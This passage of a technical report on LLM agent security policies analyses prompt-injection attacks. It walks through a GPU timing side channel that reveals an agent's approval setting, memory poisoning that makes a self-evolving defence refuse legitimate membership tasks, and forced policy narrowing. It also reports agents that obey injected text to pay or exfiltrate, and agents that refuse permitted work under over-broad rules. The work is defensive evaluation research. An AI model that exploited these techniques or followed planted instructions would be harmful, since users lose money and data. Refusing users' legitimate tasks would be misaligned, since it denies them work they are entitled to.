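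When a payment's recipient is named only in a document, a fixed policy like CoDA's must either forbid the payment or allow payment to anyone. An updating policy like Progent's must trust a model to read the right recipient from text that an attacker may have written. CoDA avoids some of this problem in the travel and workspace tasks by using typed results from approved tools, but these don't help when the recipient appears only in an unstructured letter.

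### What attackers can learn about a policy

An attacker who knows the rules can look for permitted calls that serve the attack. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a documented incident in which an allowlist of web domains let an agent upload private files to an attacker's account, because the account was on an approved service. The operator fixed this by making the enforcer check the credentials in the request as well as its destination.

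Refusals are one source of information for attackers, because the stated reason helps a hijacked agent as much as one that hasn't been hijacked. When Shi and colleagues blocked an agent from deleting a medical database, it rewrote its code with the correct function and finished the user's task. If a hijacked agent tries to pay $5,000 and is told the limit is $100, it can then try to pay exactly $100.

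Hiding the reason for a refusal doesn't help much with numerical limits. In this invented case, an agent told only "blocked" could halve the sum each time and reach an allowed payment of about $78 on its seventh attempt. It helps more with a rule about recipients, because halving doesn't help the agent guess an address. A cap on refusals, such as the limit of ten in Conseca's prototype, also gives a hijacked agent fewer attempts.

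Some developers put the rules in the agent's prompt so that the agent doesn't waste time on forbidden calls. A hijacked agent can then read the rules without triggering a refusal, and can repeat them to the attacker if it has any way to send a message.

The attacker may not need a leak at all. Progent's code is public, so he can run it on his own computer, type in the request he expects the user to make and read the policies that it produces. The victim's policy may differ in detail, but repeated runs would show which mistakes the generator makes most often. (This is an inference, and the published tests don't include such an attacker.)

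#### Timing on a shared processor

Fu and colleagues demonstrate a more unusual leak. They studied an agent whose system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, contained an approval setting that either required the agent to ask before a consequential action or let it act first. The attacker never saw the prompt or the agent's answers, but ran a program on the same graphics processor (GPU) as the agent.

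The leak comes from a common model architecture called mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and only a few of them run for each token. The text earlier in the prompt affects which ones run. Changing the approval setting therefore slightly changes the work that the processor does on the rest of the prompt, even when the user's task stays the same. The attack proceeds like this:

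1. The attacker runs the same model with each of the two settings on a known task and records the timing.
2. While the victim's agent processes that task, the attacker repeatedly runs a tiny program on the shared processor and measures how long it takes.
3. The attacker picks the setting whose recorded timing is closer.

In the main test, the method identified the setting in 94.2% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 88.8% of the time even on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both settings, so watching the agent's behaviour would not have revealed the setting.

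The attacker has to share a processor with the victim, know the model, the task and both possible settings, and have no interference from a third customer's work. An observer on a different processor saw nothing useful. The attacker's measurements also raised the agent's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator might notice. Measuring less often cut the delay to 3.8 seconds but lowered accuracy to 62.5%.

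PolicySniff poses a smaller threat when a model writes a policy for each request, because there are far more than two possible policies and the attacker would have to profile each candidate. The rules also needn't be in the agent's prompt, because the enforcer holds them. Fu and colleagues report that moving the approval rule to a trusted program outside the model defeated their timing classifier, provided that the program received reliable information about each action. However, the generator still processes the request and writes the rules, and they didn't test whether its timing leaks anything.

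Where the attack applies, the attacker learns which agents act without asking for approval. This doesn't make the injection more persuasive, but it lets the attacker choose victims whose agents will take the last step without a person there to refuse it.

Given these routes, a developer shouldn't rely on keeping the rules secret. A test that hides the policy from the attacker is useful for estimating ordinary risk, but it gives little evidence about the risk from an attacker who has studied the system. The worst-case test that Tiffany and colleagues used for Sapien avoids this problem by assuming the attacker knows the policy and controls the agent.

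### What a convincing test would need

The published adaptive tests differ in what they let the attacker do.

| Test | Can hostile text reach the model that writes the rules? | Attack method | Stated limit on attempts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, April 2025 | Yes, during updates | Three hand-written additions | Each ran once | GPT-4o as agent and generator |
| Progent, current version | Yes, during updates | Two hand-written attacks and AgentVigil | None given | GPT-4o in the main experiments |
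| CoDA | No | Genetic search | 100 injections per pair | 2026 models write the rules, diffusion models act |

No row combines an exposed generator, a search with a known budget and current models in both roles. That combination would most closely match the situation of a company that deploys an updating policy today.

The number of attempts matters because even a weak attack can succeed if repeated enough. For example, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Even if a user receives only one hostile email, the attacker can first test many versions on his own copy of the system. A useful report would therefore give the attack success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts, and state whether the attacker saw the policy.

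The generator also needs to be an explicit target with its own score. After each update, the tester could submit the attacker's intended call to the enforcer and record whether the new policy allows it, whatever the agent does next. This would measure P(W) directly and catch cases in which the generator failed but the agent happened to ignore the injection. The search could use the same score as its reward. Each attempt would then need only the model calls that update the policy, instead of a complete run of the agent, and the enforcer's check adds almost nothing, since Progent's took about two thousandths of a second per task. (This is a suggestion, not a published method.)

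The tester should then measure P(C | W and E) by running the agent on the attempts that widened the policy, because its average compliance may be much lower than on these attempts. Repeating the test with a different model as the agent would show how much of the success came from using the same model to write the policy and act as the agent. Replacing the attack text with harmless text of the same length would show how much came from the extra text alone. This control is useful because Progent's attempt to stop updates suggests that extra text can change the agent's behaviour in unintended ways.

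Testers should report results separately for each setting, with counts. Progent's rate was 4.0% overall but 12.5% in banking, and CoDA's rates of zero in other settings each come from a few dozen attacks. Testers should also report the number of task and goal pairs for which at least one attack succeeded. That number is closer to what an attacker with several methods would achieve than the average for any single method is.

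Finally, tests need current models as both the agent and the policy generator, and a strong result for one doesn't carry over to the other. A newer agent may ignore nearly every injection, which would make the system look safe even if its generator still accepted false account numbers. A newer generator may resist the hand-written attacks that fooled GPT-4o but still fail against attacks found by search. The undefended agent in CoDA's tests failed this way after resisting almost all of the fixed injections.

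## Attacks that make the policy too strict

The tests so far count an attack as successful only if the agent does something for the attacker. But an attacker could also harm the user by making the policy generator write rules that block the user's own work. A saboteur could stop a company from paying its suppliers, and a thief could make a policy so obstructive that the user turns it off.

Most defences don't count these attacks as breaches. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences. All of them protect the integrity of the agent's actions and 17 also protect confidential data, but none protects availability, the agent's ability to keep working for its user. Tiffany and colleagues promise safety but "not liveness" for Sapien. An injection that makes the agent stop or refuse the task produces no unauthorized tool call, so Sapien doesn't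 intervene.

The idea is older than language models. In the 2000s, researchers built systems that detected new network worms and automatically wrote signatures, the patterns a filter uses to block matching traffic. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) described how an attacker could make such a system write a signature that blocks normal traffic. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) applied the same idea to language models, using false positives from their safeguards to block legitimate requests.

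An overly strict policy written for one request blocks only that task, but overly strict rules that a system learns and keeps can block the same kind of work indefinitely.

### How Self-Evolving Defense learns its rules

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, describe a system (SED) that learns security rules from its own agent's failures. SED works in a loop:

1. When a request arrives, a retriever picks up to three stored rules that resemble it most, with no more than two from any family of related rules. It also picks the more general rule above each of them.
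2. SED adds these rules to the agent's system prompt, and the agent does the task.
3. Afterwards, a language model acting as judge reads the whole run, including the request, the agent's actions and the tool results. If it finds no harm, SED stores nothing.
4. If the agent did something harmful, a model called the synthesiser writes up to three rules. Each rule has a scope, a list of warning signs and a list of responses.
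5. An organiser merges each new rule with a similar one, groups it with related rules or adds it separately.

The synthesiser acts as a policy generator, but nothing enforces the rules. The agent reads them as text and decides whether they apply.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, SED cut attack success on AgentDojo from 49.0% to 0.42% and left utility without an attack unchanged at 89.7%. The attack success rate does not measure whether the agent completes the user's task. In one printed example, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, but the file contained planted text and no charges. Without a defence, the agent sent $50 to the attacker. With SED, it recognized the injection and asked the user whom to pay. This counts as a blocked attack, although the bill remained unpaid in both runs.

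Le and colleagues acknowledge that SED's memory could accumulate overly strict rules, and their tests show a small effect of this kind. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step misuse that also includes harmless tasks, SED wrote 14 rules from 11 harmful runs. With those rules fixed, the agent's score on harmless tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and its refusal rate rose from 0% to 5.1%. When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score was 63.1%. Some of these tasks had a legitimate goal but included a step that looked harmful, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked those runs as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks.

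### One injection, many refusals

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, turn this learning loop into an attack. Their attacker can plant text in content the agent retrieves but can't directly change SED's memory or rules. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, the planted text asks the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The attack then proceeds like this:

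1. The agent obeys and adds the outsider.
2. The judge correctly marks the run as harmful.
3. The synthesiser writes a rule that is too broad. It should tell the agent to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted content, but it treats membership changes themselves as unsafe.
4. When a user later asks the agent to add or invite someone, SED retrieves the rule and the agent refuses.

SED's own judge decided which runs to store. Noor and Jiang report that the released AgentDojo evaluation instead makes this decision with the benchmark's answer key, which a real deployment wouldn't have. If the published 0.42% came from that code, it is weak evidence of how SED performs when its judge makes mistakes.

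The protected agent ran on Nemotron-lightning-3.5, a 30-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did the judging and wrote the rules for SED. Noor and Jiang compared a poisoned memory with an ordinary one containing a single injection of a different kind. They froze each memory and had the agent attempt five legitimate membership and invitation tasks and four unrelated tasks, repeating the experiment ten times.

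With the ordinary memory, the agent completed all 50 attempts at the legitimate tasks. After one poisoned run, it completed only 18 (36%). It still completed all the unrelated tasks, and none of 60 attempts at the original injection succeeded. In a second batch, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate tasks under the poisoned memory. Noor and Jiang attribute the difference to variation in the service that hosts the models. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the poisoned memory blocked at least one legitimate request in every repetition of both batches.

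More poisoned runs did not broaden the rule, and harmless use did not remove it. As harmless tasks accumulated, the agent's success rate recovered to roughly 60–65%, but requests to add several people at once were still affected.

The planted text only has to request a membership change, which is a goal an ordinary intruder might have. Someone who simply wants to get into a private channel could therefore cause the same refusals without intending to. An attacker who causes them deliberately gives up an injection that works, since SED blocks it from then on. (These two points are inferences from the results.)

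### Agents that ignore the injection

The attack can't start unless the protected agent first obeys the planted text, because otherwise SED has no harmful run to learn from. Noor and Jiang tested how often undefended agents obeyed such text.

| Agent model | Added an outsider in Slack | Added a payee in banking |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-lightning-3.5 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
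| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted all 16 injections in a separate banking test. Noor and Jiang describe it as resistant in Slack too, but they report no Slack figure.

These results are weak evidence that the newer models are safe. If one injection in four worked, eight attempts would all fail about 10% of the time, and an attacker needs only one success. The injections were also not found by searching for ones that work against each model, and a search of that kind broke an agent in the CoDA tests that had seemed resistant.

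Poisoning also caused refusals with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, but less consistently, because the synthesiser sometimes wrote a suitably narrow rule. The reported success rate of 44% doesn't fit two tasks with ten repetitions each, which could only give multiples of 5%. Noor and Jiang treat the result as a sign that the attack transfers rather than as a measurement, which seems right.

### Direct attacks that failed

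Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks on SED, and all of them failed.

| Attack | Aim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stored instructions | Get the planted text copied into a rule | The synthesiser wrote a defensive rule without copying the text |
| Extra memories | Crowd out a useful rule | SED retrieves rules by relevance, so the useful one still ranked high |
| Related rules | Lead the organiser to generalize them into an unsafe rule | The organiser kept or strengthened the protection |
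| Forged receipts | Convince the judge that harm occurred | The judge relied on the agent's actions and was wrong in 0 of 10 cases |
| Divided harm | Hide a harmful result in harmless-looking steps | The judge recognized the harm in all 3 cases |

The forged receipts included fake audit logs, system notices and confirmations from other software. They matter most for over-restriction, because an attacker who could fool the judge this way wouldn't need an obedient agent. SED would store a harmless run as an attack, and the synthesiser would write a rule against it. Ten failures don't rule this out, since a forgery that worked one time in five would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. (The link to over-restriction is an inference.)

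The judge can also make this mistake without an attacker. In controlled tests, it marked legitimate actions as harmful, including adding an internal colleague and summarizing a restricted channel for an authorized user. Noor and Jiang call this self-poisoning but did not measure how often it happens. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a similar weakness in another defence that learns rules. After the system processed four families of attacks, it refused 9.6% of a set of safe prompts because its classifier mistook phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks.

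*Membrane* (2026) presents a defence whose memory stores harmful cases alongside similar harmless ones. Noor and Jiang cite its finding that poisoning 20% of the entries raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%, but attack success only from 2.1% to 2.5%. In both systems, the defence was easier to make stricter than to break.

### Forced narrowing in Progent

Progent doesn't learn rules from one task to the next, but an attacker could still make its policy too strict during a task. This is an inference from the published procedure, not a reported attack. Shi and colleagues consider it safe to automatically apply updates that narrow the policy, but such an update may remove a permission that the task needs.

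Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill saved in a file. The request doesn't give an account number, so the first policy, P₀, allows payments to any account. The supplier's account is S and the attacker's is M.

1. The agent opens the bill, where the attacker has planted account M.
2. The update check decides that the bill may require an update.
3. The rewrite mistakes M for the supplier's account and proposes P₁, which allows payments only to M.
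4. The solver looks for a payment that P₁ allows and P₀ doesn't. There is none, so P₁ takes effect.
5. The agent has found S in the user's earlier payments and tries to pay it. The enforcer blocks the payment.

In the notation used earlier,

A(P₁) ⊆ A(P₀), pay(S) ∈ A(P₀), pay(S) ∉ A(P₁)

Progent's guarantee holds throughout, because the update allows no new call. If the agent pays M instead, P₀ already allowed the theft.

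An attacker doesn't need an account to make the policy too strict. A policy that allows nothing counts as a narrowing of any other policy, because the empty set is a subset of every set. If planted text persuades the model to drop the payment tool, or every tool, when it rewrites the policy, the solver will accept the change. The printed prompt for the rewrite contains an instruction to make the restrictions more accurate and gives security as a reason to narrow them, so removing a tool could seem like a normal response.

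An attacker who wants a forbidden call has to get past the generator, the approver and the agent. To block legitimate work, he only has to mislead the generator:

P(task blocked) = P(the rewrite removes a call the task still needs)

This attack doesn't require the agent to obey the injection, so a newer agent that ignores planted text would prevent the attack on SED but not this one.

Restoring S would be an expansion, so recovery depends on the approver.

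| Progent setting | Does P₁ take effect? | Can the agent pay S again? |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | No | It never lost the permission |
| Deny all expansions | Yes | No |
| Approve all expansions | Yes | Yes, if the rewrite proposes S |
| Human review | Yes | Only if the reviewer agrees |

Denying all expansions was the most secure automatic setting against theft in Shi and colleagues' tests, but it also prevents the agent from loosening a policy that an attack has made too strict. A human reviewer might refuse too, because the agent would be asking to pay an account that the current policy forbids, based on something it read during the task, just as it would in an attempted theft.

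Allowing a tool in a generic policy would protect that tool from narrowing. This suits calendar search but not payments, because a hijacked agent could then make payments during any task. The hand-written adaptive attacks in the current version of Shi and colleagues' paper ask the generator to allow more tools, so they don't test whether an attacker can force it to narrow the policy.

A hijacked agent can also waste the permissions it has. In Conseca's prototype, it could keep making forbidden calls until the limit of ten refusals ended the task. Under a Sapien policy that allows one email, it could send Alice an empty message, after which the enforcer would block the real one. (Both are inferences from the designs.)

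### Users who switch the policy off

If an agent keeps refusing to invite colleagues, its user will probably look for a way around the rules, such as clearing the memory or turning off the defence. In Noor and Jiang's tests, the injection that failed all 60 times against the poisoned memory succeeded in all six attempts against an agent with no memory. Clearing the memory would therefore restore the invitations and also let the original attack work again. An attacker could use the refusals as a first stage and return after the user has removed the defence. (This is an inference, since the experiments did not involve users.)

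Some systems let actions through when a safety check runs out of resources. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that attackers can exploit this by giving a guardrail model text that makes it reason until its resources run out.

### Testing learned rules on harmless work

One remedy is to show the synthesiser what the policy should allow. In *Membrane*, removing the criteria that separate harmful cases from harmless ones raised false refusals on AgentHarm from 6.3% to 20.5%. Noor and Jiang adapted the idea by giving SED's synthesiser one matching harmless example with each harmful run.

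They also built a check that needs no hand-picked example, which they call a broadness-check gate. It runs before SED stores a rule:

1. A model writes eight legitimate requests of the same kind, such as inviting a colleague, without seeing the test tasks.
2. Ordinary code checks whether the rule covers an action such as adding or inviting without considering who requested it. A model also judges whether the rule would reject any of the eight requests.
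3. If either check finds the rule too broad, the synthesiser adds an exemption for legitimate requests. It has two attempts.
4. The gate accepts a rewritten rule that still detects the original attack and is no longer too broad. If neither attempt works, it keeps the least broad version that detects the attack and logs the case.

The table shows how often the agent completed the legitimate tasks.

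| Condition | Nemotron-lightning-3.5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned rules | 52% | 44% |
| With one harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With the gate | 88% | 60% |

The original injection still failed every time in all these conditions. With Nemotron, bulk additions succeeded in eight of ten repetitions with the gate and in three with the single example. Neither remedy is clearly better, because this difference could be chance and the order reverses with gpt-oss-120b.

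In some of the remaining failures, the rule contained the right exemption but the agent refused anyway. An enforcer wouldn't misapply a correct rule this way, but it would need a reliable record of who made each request.

This report calls the gate's rewrite an expansion because the new rule allows the agent to do more. The gate checks only that the rule still detects the original attack, so a new exemption could let a variation of that attack through. Noor and Jiang tested security only with the original injection, so their results don't rule this out.

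A stronger check would replay saved harmless tasks with the new rule in place and reject the rule if a task that used to succeed now fails. This would also catch cases where an agent misapplies a correct rule. Noor and Jiang similarly suggest checking how a rule changes the agent's behaviour before storing it permanently.

In a later paper, Chung and Mok argued that checking new signatures against a collection of normal traffic doesn't solve the problem of allergy attacks, and presented two that get past such a check. An agent's saved tasks would have gaps too, for example if nobody recorded the yearly audit or the first order from a new supplier. An attacker could try to get a rule written that blocks only that work.

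### Expiry and review

Learned rules could also expire, for instance after 30 days. SED revises rules with a poor success rate, but this may not catch over-strict ones. If a "success" only means that no harm occurred, a rule that makes the agent refuse everything has a perfect record. Expiry would remove such a rule regardless of its record, but it would also remove good rules, and an attacker who had kept the old injection could try it again. Replaying both the original attack and the harmless tasks on the expiry date would show whether to renew the rule, rewrite it or drop it. (This is a suggestion and not a published method.)

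Progent needs a different remedy because its narrowings end with the task. Asking the user about every narrowing would bring back the constant prompts that the solver was meant to avoid. Code could instead flag the few that remove the last permitted call to a tool that pays or sends something. It could also flag an update that replaces "any account" with a single account, unless the account number came from a dedicated field in a trusted tool's output.

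Another option is to wait until a narrowing blocks something. Progent could keep P₀ and check each refused call against it. If P₀ would have allowed the call, the user would see a question about that exact payment, with a note that the original policy allowed it and that an update made after the agent read the bill removed it. The question would appear only when a call was refused, and the note would tell the user that the policy may have been wrong. A hijacked agent could trigger the same question for the attacker's account after a correct narrowing, so the user would still have to know who should be paid. (Both versions of this review are suggestions.)
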